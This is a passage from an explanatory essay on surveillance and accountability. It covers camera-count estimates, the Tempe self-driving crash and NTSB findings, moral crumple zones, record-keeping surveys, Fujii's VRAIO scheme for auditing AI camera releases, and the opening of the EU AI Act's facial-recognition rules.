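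The researchers then had to estimate how many cameras they had missed. In San Francisco they confirmed 398. An average image covered 24 metres, so 100,000 images covered 2,400 km of roadside. The city has 3,101 km of road, or 6,202 km counting both sides, which means that the images covered about 39% of it. On a separate set of labelled images, the software had found 63% of the cameras. The estimate for the whole city is therefore:

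398 ÷ (0.39 × 0.63) ≈ 1,600 cameras

That is about one camera for every two kilometres of road. Estimates for the other cities ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul.

The 63% detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because Sheng and colleagues measured it only in San Francisco and applied it everywhere. If the software found only half the cameras in another city, the true total there would be 26% higher than their estimate. The published margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Small doorbell cameras are also hard to see in the images, and indoor cameras do not appear at all.

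A coding error also led the researchers to use the oldest image from their chosen period at each point, when they had meant to use the newest. That period began in 2015 for London, Paris and the American cities, but in 2007 for Seoul, Tokyo, Singapore and Bangkok. The ranking therefore compares cities at different dates, and its figures are a poor guide to how many cameras there are today. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how camera numbers had changed over time.

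A comparison within the American cities is more useful. Annotators found cameras in 0.38% of images from neighbourhoods where half the residents belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 0.2% where a tenth did. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for city and for whether an area was residential, commercial or industrial. Residents could use this to question where their city places cameras. But the images usually don't show who owns a camera, whether it works or who can watch the footage, so they would first have to find out whom to ask.

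### Volunteers who map plate readers

DeFlock is a volunteer project that maps automated licence-plate readers, which are cameras that record the number plates of passing vehicles with the time and place. Its name refers to Flock Safety, a large American supplier of these cameras. Volunteers add each reader's position, and often the direction it faces, to OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit.

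A volunteer standing under a pole can identify a reader that would be a few blurred pixels in a street image. Residents can also use the map to see which readers lie on the way to a clinic or a place of worship, which a citywide estimate cannot show. However, the map's coverage is uneven, so an area without markers may lack volunteers rather than readers.

Two separate surveys of the same town would give a rough estimate of how many readers are unmapped. Suppose one group finds 40 readers and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's readers. If it is equally likely to find any reader, its 30 are about half of all the readers in town, so the total is about 60. Together the groups have found 50, which leaves about ten unmapped. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous readers.

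Residents can use a map to raise specific locations with the council or police, and journalists can compare it with official lists. The map does not show who has searched the readers' data or why.

### The right to film, and what a film leaves out

In 2007 Simon Glik used a phone to film Boston police officers arresting a man on Boston Common. The officers arrested Glik too, under a law against secret recording. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers filming police in a public place, and Boston later paid Glik $170,000. Most other federal appeals courts have recognised a similar right. People who film may not obstruct officers, and courts allow reasonable limits on the time and place of filming.

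The right to record helps most when the disputed conduct happens where people can see it. If a plate reader's alert leads police to stop the wrong driver, a passer-by can film the stop and photograph the reader. Neither the video nor the photograph would show the alert, the list the system checked, or why it matched the car, because that information is on a server. The First Amendment also restricts the government rather than private companies, so it does not require a warehouse to let staff film its equipment or require Uber to explain a fare.

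Test accounts reveal somewhat more about what happens on a company's servers. Wilson and Mislove went to court over plans to test job sites with fictitious accounts, which would have broken the sites' terms of use. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, DC, held that breaking such terms was not in itself a crime under the main US anti-hacking law, but a company can still close the accounts.

European data law goes further by giving people rights over what is on the server. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its algorithmic decisions. Uber did not comply, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

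In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after 171 French drivers complained. It cited the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and on informing people about the use of their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, without proper warning or adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the case concerned practices from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber will appeal.

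The drivers had found a forum that could question and punish Uber, but the fine came more than three years after the period it covered and does not itself compensate them. It also concerned lost accounts, not pay. TaxiPoint reports that Worker Info Exchange's international arm has since brought a collective claim in Amsterdam over Uber's pay and job-allocation software, on behalf of drivers in seven countries. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations.

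### Passengers, retaliation and unpaid work

Records that expose a company's conduct can also harm other people. A driver's trip history may reveal where a passenger lives, and a forum where workers review clients can spread a false accusation against one of them. Mapping a license plate reader on a public pole harms nobody's privacy, but mapping every doorbell camera would reveal which households have one.

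Careful design can reduce these risks. FairFare calculates a take rate from the fare, fees and tip for each ride, so it doesn't need the passenger's name. Binns and colleagues processed the drivers' files on a dedicated laptop at Worker Info Exchange's office and removed names and other sensitive details before analysing the data elsewhere. Neither team could make its data entirely anonymous, because a pattern of working times and places may still identify a driver.

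Retaliation is harder to prevent through software design. FairFare stores names separately from trips and lets drivers delete their records, but Calacci and colleagues concede that a company might use a subpoena to learn who took part. Drivers must also trust Argyle with access to their accounts. Workers therefore need both secure software and legal protection against losing an account for contributing evidence. The Colorado law helps somewhat because it requires a fairer process when a company deactivates a driver.

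The objection about unpaid labour seems to us the strongest of these. Someone who already spends hours waiting for work should not also have to audit the company that assigns it. A specialist organisation can do much of the auditing, but Worker Info Exchange needed lawyers, complaints to regulators and years of recruiting to obtain its data. Where lawmakers know which figures matter, they can require companies to disclose them, as Colorado did with fares. Drivers there no longer have to risk their accounts by asking passengers what they paid. They must still work out the take rate themselves and pool their results to see a pattern.

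## Why a good record can leave nobody answerable

Uber drivers had to go to court for their data, and the Key Largo plaintiffs hired a hacker to recover theirs. Even when a record is complete and public from the start, accountability can fail, as it partly did after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the car's data and video for the whole trip, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last seconds in detail:

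| Seconds before impact | What the car's data contain |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
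| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; "action suppression" begins |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

### What the timeline leaves out

The software's design had a more serious flaw than the poor object recognition a reader might infer from this timeline alone. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that Herzberg was walking into the car's path. The phrase "action suppression" also needs explaining. It refers to a one-second pause during which the car would not brake, and the software did not alert the backup driver when the pause began.

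Even the video was misleading, because the street was clearly better lit than it looks on screen. Herzberg becomes visible in the footage only about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 125 feet away. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found they could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet, though that figure is generous because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there.

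Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works and can govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, and several apply to recordings and logs:

- *Volume.* Important information can get lost in a mass of records. Sometimes this is an accident, but an organisation can also do it deliberately, for instance by answering a request with hundreds of reams of paper.
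- *Burden.* Transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what it means, as if they all had the time and skill.
- *Expertise.* Professions control who can do their work and who counts as an expert. In Tempe, the people who best understood action suppression worked for Uber.
- *Power.* Exposure changes little if the people exposed feel no shame and no institution can use the information against them. It may even make the public more cynical.

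Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and machines it connects, instead of only inside it. For the Tempe crash, this means examining the backup driver's working conditions, her supervisors and the state's rules as well as the software.

### Asking for reasons as well as data

A forum can demand reasons as well as examine what it can see. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The NTSB accepted that a pause could be reasonable in a system under development. It was more critical of a second rule, which kept the car from braking hard when doing so could soften a collision but not prevent it.

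A rough calculation suggests how much that rule mattered. When the pause began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police tests found that its brakes could slow it at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 68 feet if they worked instantly. If the brakes needed 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39. The log contains the speeds, but we know that the weak braking was a choice only because Uber explained it.

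Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo built into the car, to avoid possible radar interference. The interference may well have been a real concern, but after the crash Uber solved it by changing the frequency of its own radar, and left Volvo's system on.

A forum can also check the reasons people give against recorded data. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet connected to the self-driving system just before the crash, but the tablet's records contained no such activity.

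Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* defends Onora O'Neill's argument, from her 2002 Reith Lectures, that people who must explain themselves publicly may become evasive. A head teacher, for example, may write a report so bland that it is useless. This is a bigger problem for published statements than for answers to an investigator, who can ask a follow-up question and check the log.

The reply therefore depends on a forum that knows what to ask. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make this point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Ordinary readers and engineers need different things. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* proposes accounts that are relevant and useful to particular publics. A pedestrian in Tempe would learn more from a paragraph on why the car did not brake than from its lidar data.

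### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the comparison for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human in this way protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room workers shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, and the indirect reading was wrong.

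Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat because the system's structure helps direct the blame. Under US certification rules, for example, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

The pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had blamed the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

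The Tempe crash fits that expectation. Within days, television stations were replaying a clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the backup driver.

### What the inward-facing camera showed

The full video was worse for Vasquez than the clip. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time, or nearly eleven minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up from the final glance about one second before impact.

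The camera recorded where the backup driver looked but not what she was looking at. It had filmed her putting a phone in the console before the trip, and streaming records showed that a television programme played on her account throughout the drive. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that her lawyers later said the programme was on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. But she had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and the work phone was on the seat. On any of these accounts, she was not watching the road.

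The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time. It found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system.

But it also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Supervisors rarely watched the inward-facing videos, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 backup drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, though she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

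Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had simplified note-taking and that the change let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining driver and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

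### Who faced prosecution

The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Polk gave no reason for this conclusion, and recommended an expert analysis of the collision video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The analysis was sensible, given how dark the video looked, but it could produce evidence only about the driver.

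Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

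The company still faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. It also stopped all testing on public roads for nine months.

We think Tempe is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the crash and ignored her main duty, so blaming her was justified. But it was unfair that she alone faced charges, when managers had removed the second worker and neglected the videos. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns machine behaviour that nobody could predict, but the danger in Tempe was predictable. Uber even trained its backup drivers to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

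A good investigator can correct for this by following the evidence up the hierarchy, as the NTSB did. But the NTSB, which examined Uber more thoroughly than any other body, does not assign blame and could only make recommendations. US law also bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. The evidence itself was lopsided, because Uber continuously filmed its backup drivers but not the managers who decided how many people to put in a car.

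### The accountability surface

In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) suggests looking for such gaps before an accident. The "accountability surface" measures all the places where the chain of accountability may end with nobody answerable. An organisation first asks whether using a technology will make it more or less likely that someone there answers for any harm, rather than whether the technology is autonomous. It lists the ways in which the technology and the people around it could fail, and asks "With whom would the buck stop?" for each one.

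Applied to Tempe after the fact, the exercise looks like this:

| Failure | What followed |
|---|---|
| Vasquez did not watch the road | Three years of probation |
| The software discarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object | Uber changed the software |
| The car paused before emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften a collision | Uber phased out the pause and allowed the braking |
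| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Uber left it on |
| Uber removed the second worker | Uber put a second worker back in the car |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos | Uber installed cameras that report inattentive drivers immediately |
| Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for tests | The NTSB recommended one |

The changes probably made later tests safer, and preventing another death matters more than punishing a manager. But only the first row ends with a penalty for a particular person. If Uber had done the exercise in 2017, it would have had to name someone to answer for removing the second worker, and that person might have asked for more evidence that one worker was enough.

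The answer to Holland Michel's question varies among driverless vehicles. Taking the backup driver out of a robotaxi could widen accountability, because the company can no longer blame the person at the wheel. It could also move the crumple zone to the nearest human left, who may be a remote worker like the one who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus.

### How record-keeping changes the work

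Uber's new cameras sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor whenever a backup driver looked away from the road for several seconds. This was a reasonable response to Herzberg's death, but it also put the workers under closer surveillance. Chappidi and colleagues call this kind of effect *accountability capture*, where keeping records for accountability reorganises the activity being recorded, sometimes with unwanted results.

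They build on the work of Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" for the reorganisation of work so that computers can track it. Agre divided the process into five phases. Chappidi and colleagues illustrate them with software that monitors whether staff come to the office as often as a hybrid-work policy requires:

1. *Analysis.* The company breaks the activity into basic units. It studies job descriptions, performance targets and the law on dismissal to decide what it needs to know about an employee.
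2. *Articulation.* It sets rules for how these units fit together and how to measure them. "Attending the office" becomes a certain number of badge taps at the entrance over a certain number of days.
3. *Imposition.* It gets people to work in a way that fits the rules, for instance by adding a clause to their contracts that authorises monitoring.
4. *Instrumentation.* It sets up the means of collecting the data, and IT or personnel staff document how the monitoring works. Employees start to adapt to it.
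5. *Elaboration.* It stores and analyses the records, combines them with others, and adjusts the thresholds.

Many countries protect employees by law against dismissal without cause, so a company that relies on monitoring software needs records to justify its decisions. Those records describe a system that itself records people, an arrangement Chappidi and colleagues call "capture within the captured".

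Employees who learn how the software counts attendance may start "coffee badging": tapping in, staying briefly and leaving. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. A company that sets such a minimum also has to track when people leave, so it collects more data to repair a measure that its own attendance rule made unreliable.

The example illustrates Agre's original idea better than it illustrates accountability capture. Staff could discover the attendance rule from a warning email, even if the company kept no records for regulators. But the example does explain why a log can become less accurate once people know how it will be used.

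### A survey of 100 practitioners

To see whether this happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people from 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies.

Of the 100 respondents, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand. The automatic records included customer information, usage logs, performance measures and financial details.

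| Reason for keeping records | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| To check that the system works and find faults | 65% |
| To monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| To comply with law and regulation | 31% |

In 16% of cases, a law, contract or other external demand required the organisation to record something it would have preferred not to. One respondent complained that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention" of business records. This is at least partly a misunderstanding, since data protection law also limits how long organisations may keep personal data.

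Staff resistance was more common than we would have expected. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. In one organisation, people made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. An auditor there would have received complete but misleading records.

However, 58% of respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 people considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details or more serious about documentation. These responses are the best reply to the worry about accountability capture, because holding an organisation to account is often meant to change how it behaves.

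The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true figure of about 15% to 31%, and this sample was not random. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience. Managers may also see record-keeping more favourably than the people whose work it records. Because most of the records served internal purposes, the survey is weaker evidence about the effects of outside accountability than about record-keeping in general.

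### From exposing a company to watching its staff

An organisation acts through people, so a log detailed enough to explain its conduct usually describes what particular employees did. An investigator can use it to question the company, but a manager can also use it to compare employees' speed or look for someone to dismiss. One respondent said that records were useful "in case employees go rogue", and another described an "Orwellian feeling". Chappidi and colleagues note that people in low-paid or insecure jobs are particularly at risk.

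Customers and other outsiders appear in the logs too. In the survey, 41% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about users, and 29% said it recorded employees of other organisations. State agencies may want this information, and the company may exploit it. Amazon, for example, used sales records from independent sellers on its website to find profitable products and launch its own versions.

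Only 9% said their organisation recorded other people affected by the system's outcomes. This helps protect those people's privacy, but it may leave them with little evidence if they want to challenge a decision.

Three principles of data protection law would reduce surveillance by systems such as Uber's driver-facing camera. Under *purpose limitation*, Uber could use the video to prevent and investigate crashes, but not to decide which drivers are friendly enough for a bonus. Under *data minimisation*, it might store an alert and a short clip for each long glance away from the road, instead of a whole shift. Under *storage limitation*, it would delete routine clips after a few weeks and keep the full recording only after a crash or a complaint. The camera would therefore have to hold each shift's video temporarily.

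Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of accountability records for monitoring workers, and regular checks that the log's categories still describe the work properly. Few organisations seem likely to adopt these restrictions unprompted, since only 18% of respondents said the possible reuse of data was a concern. We would add a duty to record who approves the removal of a safeguard, and why. In Uber's case, a record of the decision to remove the second worker would have intruded on far fewer people than the driver videos did, and it would have identified a manager for investigators to question.

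Keeping less data can also deprive a forum of evidence it needs. A British police force that used face recognition deleted the images of people the system did not match to its watchlist. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. To find out whether it wrongly flags women more often than men, for instance, an auditor has to know how many women and men walked past the camera without being flagged.

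## Auditing an AI camera network without viewing its footage

An auditor who checks a surveillance system by viewing its footage is also watching the people in it. If the British force had kept its images for an auditor, the auditor would have had a record of where every passer-by had been.

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, wants to audit AI camera networks without viewing most of their footage, using a scheme called the Verifiable Record of AI Output (VRAIO). A network's operator has to declare the purpose of everything the network releases, and an independent body checks the declaration without seeing the release itself. Auditors open only a random sample of the releases. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Fujii's latest paper, in the journal *Smart Cities*, applies the scheme to streets with enough cameras to follow people and vehicles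 continuously.

Such a network could help find missing people. Police in Tokyo's Arakawa ward receive about 100 reports a year of missing children and elderly people with dementia, according to the South China Morning Post's *Privacy fears as Japan uses AI facial recognition cameras* (2026). Tracking a lost child from street to street could save the child's life, but a stalker with access to the cameras could track anyone just as easily.

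### From viewing logs to AI outputs

*Abuse Prevention of Street Camera Network by Browsing-History Disclosure* (Fujii, Yoshiura et al., 2016) proposed that city staff who wanted to view a street camera should first send a third party's server their identity, a reason code, the camera and the time period. The server would grant permission and publish the whole viewing history on the internet. *Realization of safe and worry-free community using security camera system* (Fujii, 2018) reports that Fujii's team built cameras that logged every viewing and installed 40 of them at five sites in the city of Kiryu.

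The team expected publication to expose abuse. But a reader might notice a strange request and still miss a plausible lie, because a published reason code looks the same whether it is true or false.

VRAIO covers anything an AI system releases, such as an alert or a person's location, and adds audits to catch lies. It does not limit what the cameras record or how the AI analyses the footage. Gunma University's *Regulation of AI output* explains that controlling outputs may be more practical than anonymising huge amounts of footage or controlling an AI's opaque inner workings. Anonymous footage would also be little help in finding a particular child. The disadvantage is that the network still holds a record of everyone's movements.

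### How a release leaves the network

Fujii gives a fuller account of the mechanism in *No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026). A release goes through five steps:

1. *Firewall.* The AI system sits behind an outbound firewall, which blocks anything it tries to send out. An independent third party, the Recorder, manages the firewall.
2. *Declaration.* The operator declares which cameras and what time range the release covers, and its purpose.
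3. *Check.* The Recorder compares the declaration with the Rules, a public list of permitted purposes and conditions that a government agency draws up through democratic procedures. The Recorder has no decryption keys, so it cannot view the footage.
4. *Ledger.* The Recorder writes the declaration and its decision to a tamper-resistant ledger, which could use a hash chain. The entry includes a fingerprint of the released file. If the declaration fits the Rules, the firewall opens.
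5. *Audit.* Without warning, auditors select a past release, obtain the file and compare it with the declaration. The fingerprint shows whether the operator has given them the file on record.

The fingerprint is reliable only if the firewall calculates it from the outgoing file. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could register the fingerprint of a harmless video and send out a different video. The firewall can calculate the fingerprint even when the file is encrypted.

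Auditors have to view some footage during spot checks. In *Governing AI Output in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which applies VRAIO to driverless cars, Fujii concedes that these checks are an exception to the rule against seeing content, because the operator has to let inspectors decrypt the files. The exception is fairly small: if auditors open 2% of releases, they never see the rest, or any of the footage that stays inside the network.

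### A false search for a missing child

Suppose an operator declares that it needs footage from twelve cameras to find a missing child, but wants to follow a journalist. The Rules permit searches for missing children, so the Recorder approves the request. The Recorder can check whether the declared purpose is allowed, but not whether the operator is telling the truth.

An audit can expose the lie because the declaration mentions a child but the released video follows an adult. The auditors can then use the ledger to identify the request and the operator behind it. Zorz lists the possible consequences as administrative penalties, criminal liability and public disclosure of the violation.

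The Rules can also make lying harder by requiring evidence. For a missing child, this might be a court's search authorisation, or a guardian's request together with the name of the police officer who confirmed it. Auditors would check these against court or police records, where an invented authorisation would not appear.

*No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* adds a score, L, for how likely a release is to comply with the Rules. It multiplies a score for the purpose by a score for the content:

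L = L_purpose × L_content

For example, a well-documented search might score 0.95 for its purpose. If the release covers only the child's route, it might score 0.9 for content, which gives 0.86 overall. If it covers every pedestrian in the district for a week, the content score might fall to 0.1 and the overall score to about 0.1. A sealed program calculates L and always gives the same answer for the same facts, so auditors can repeat the calculation and catch an operator who has inflated the score. But people must decide how much each fact should count, and we would not put much trust in precise scores until the detailed rules, which Fujii leaves for later research, are worked out.

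A more careful liar could defeat both the score and the audit. For example, a child might really be missing and have walked past a political demonstration. The authorisation would be genuine and the video would match the declaration, but an officer who received it could use it to identify demonstrators. Fujii requires any AI system that receives a release to operate under VRAIO too, but this does not control what a person does after watching a video. The Rules could reduce the risk by requiring the AI to blur everyone except the child.

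Residents could compare the number of people searched for with the number of missing-person reports, without opening any file. If a ward like Arakawa receives about 100 such reports a year and its ledger contains searches for 400 different people, somebody should ask the operator why.

### How large the penalty has to be

Fujii told Zorz that no single audit rate or penalty suits every case. The expected cost of being caught should be greater than the expected benefit of misuse, so misuse is deterred when:

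chance of being caught × sanction > gain

Suppose auditors open 2% of releases, every audit of a misuse exposes it, and an operator gains $10,000 from each misuse. The sanction has to exceed $500,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.02) to make misuse unprofitable on average. An operator who misuses the network 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of escaping detection.

The calculation assumes that auditors choose releases at random, that the sanction always follows, and that the offender can pay it and weighs the average gain against the average loss. It also assumes that an audit never misses a misuse, which is optimistic given how easily an officer could exploit a genuine search. If audits expose only half the misuses they examine, the required sanction doubles:

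| Releases audited | Misuses an audit exposes | Sanction must exceed | Chance of catching someone who does it 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | $500,000 | 64% |
| 2% | Half | $1,000,000 | 39% |
| 10% | All | $100,000 | 99% |
| 10% | Half | $200,000 | 92% |

A control-room employee who sells someone's movements for $10,000 could probably not pay a $500,000 fine, so prison or the loss of a career may be a stronger deterrent. A higher audit rate would also allow smaller penalties, but auditing 10% of releases instead of 2% would have auditors view five times as much private footage. The dilemma that VRAIO addresses therefore remains in the choice between severe penalties and more viewing of private footage.

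Auditors could concentrate on the most sensitive purposes. Suppose a network makes 10,000 releases a year, 500 of them for missing people, and auditors can open 200. If they spend half their audits on missing-person searches, they check 20% of those, and a sanction above $50,000 is enough to deter false declarations. But they check only about 1% of the other releases, where the sanction would have to exceed $950,000. An operator who knew this would declare a different false purpose, so auditors should change the allocation often and keep it secret.

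Penalties of this size would be unfair for honest mistakes. Fujii would treat a mistake as honest if the operator had traced each fact to its source as the Rules required. If a court record used by such an operator later proved wrong, the operator would receive guidance and closer auditing instead of punishment. A fund that operators pay into could compensate anyone the mistake harmed.

### Misuse that the audits miss

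Fujii concedes that the firewall keeps no record of output that bypasses it, such as footage an engineer copies directly from a disk. The chance of an audit is then zero, so the deterrence condition fails however large the sanction is. Heavy penalties for false declarations might push dishonest staff towards this route. Preventing such theft depends on ordinary computer security and on colleagues who notice and report it. Fujii proposes large rewards for whistleblowers, which seem particularly useful here because a colleague can report a theft that isn't recorded in the ledger.

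Fujii's version of the firewall for driverless cars lets data move freely within a company's own system, because checking every message between cars would be impractical. A camera network should not extend this exemption to its control room, because staff there could then watch people without declaring anything.

The operators might also get the Recorder to serve their interests instead of checking them. Fujii suggests giving the job to a judicial body, or to an independent one between the administration and the courts, with several parties overseeing it, but has not named an existing institution. In the 2025 paper, software rotates certified auditors and assigns them at random, and a public record shows who audited what.

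Rotating auditors makes it harder for an operator to rely on one friendly auditor, but it does not protect against a captured Recorder. In the same paper, the Recorder selects the releases for inspection, so it could keep choosing harmless ones. We would take that choice away from it, for instance by using public lottery numbers to determine which ledger entries auditors open. Fujii also expects operators to help pay for audits. A compulsory levy would be safer than direct payment, because an auditor whose income depends on an operator has a reason to be lenient.

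VRAIO does not check whether the Rules are fair, which is the most serious of the limits Fujii concedes. If a city permitted its network to track anyone who visits a mosque, operators could declare that purpose truthfully, the Recorder would approve every request, and auditors would find no violations. The ledger would at least give the people affected evidence for a legal challenge, if a court would hear one. Fujii expects democratic debate to correct bad Rules over time, but a majority may accept a rule that harms only a minority.

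Fujii had not started building a VRAIO prototype when the 2025 paper appeared. Gunma University (2026) describes joint research with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore on applying the scheme to monitored public spaces. The Kiryu cameras tested the logging of human viewers, but not the firewall or the audits.

### What counts as acceptance

Even flawless audits might not reassure people on the street. As in the panopticon, someone may avoid a demonstration merely because a camera could be recording it. Fujii therefore counts the public as accepting a network only if three conditions hold:

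- People say that they accept it.
- Their reason is that they have experienced no harm or have received a benefit.
- They have not changed their routes, what information they look for, what they say, or whether they join assemblies.

A resident who approves of the cameras but takes a longer way home to avoid them fails the third condition. A resident who agrees to the cameras only because they are unavoidable fails the second, and Fujii would call that person resigned.

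*No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* notes that Japan's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, COCOA, quickly became well known, but that its use was linked to how much people trusted it. Those who distrusted the app could choose not to install it. Because pedestrians cannot opt out of a street camera, their distrust may show only in their behaviour, such as where they go or what they no longer do.

In an earlier trial, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and sent notice to all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, but the trial did not measure whether they changed their behaviour. It therefore could not establish the third condition, and favourable opinions alone are not enough under Fujii's own test. Eleven cameras also cannot follow people continuously through a neighbourhood, so residents were judging a much milder system than the one Fujii now proposes.

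The trial had one advantage over a general opinion poll, because participants answered questions about cameras on their own streets. *Balancing privacy and trust*, from Dublin City University, reports that people judge the privacy risks of traffic sensors more harshly when a sensor is planned for a road they know. It advises local authorities not to infer public confidence from headline approval ratings.

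Fujii would measure behaviour through anonymous surveys. He expects little avoidance if the network controls information properly. He also wants to measure the opposite effect, which might include people using a street more because they feel safer there. Surveys are a reasonable start, but people may not remember small changes in their habits, and those most afraid of being tracked may not believe the surveys are anonymous.

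Direct observation would help, but only if it begins early. Once cameras cover every street, nobody can choose a route without them, so unchanged routes no longer show that people are comfortable. A city could install the cameras in stages, choose the order of the streets at random, and have people count pedestrians by hand before and after. If foot traffic fell on the streets with new cameras and rose on those still without them, the city would have evidence that people were avoiding the cameras, even if approval ratings were high.

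## Laws and public controls for systems that watch people

VRAIO would check whether a camera network keeps to its rules, but somebody has to make those rules and give them legal force. Legislatures, courts and city councils already do this for facial recognition, licence-plate readers, police drones and robotaxi cameras. Some of their controls determine in advance whether anyone may use a system to watch people, while others help people find out afterwards how it was used. The event that needs explaining is usually a misuse, such as an officer looking up an ex-partner's car, and the best evidence is a record of the search rather than a photograph of the car.

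### Facial recognition in the EU

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. In practice this mostly means live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist while they are still nearby. The Act allows it for three purposes:

- finding missing people, or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
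- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
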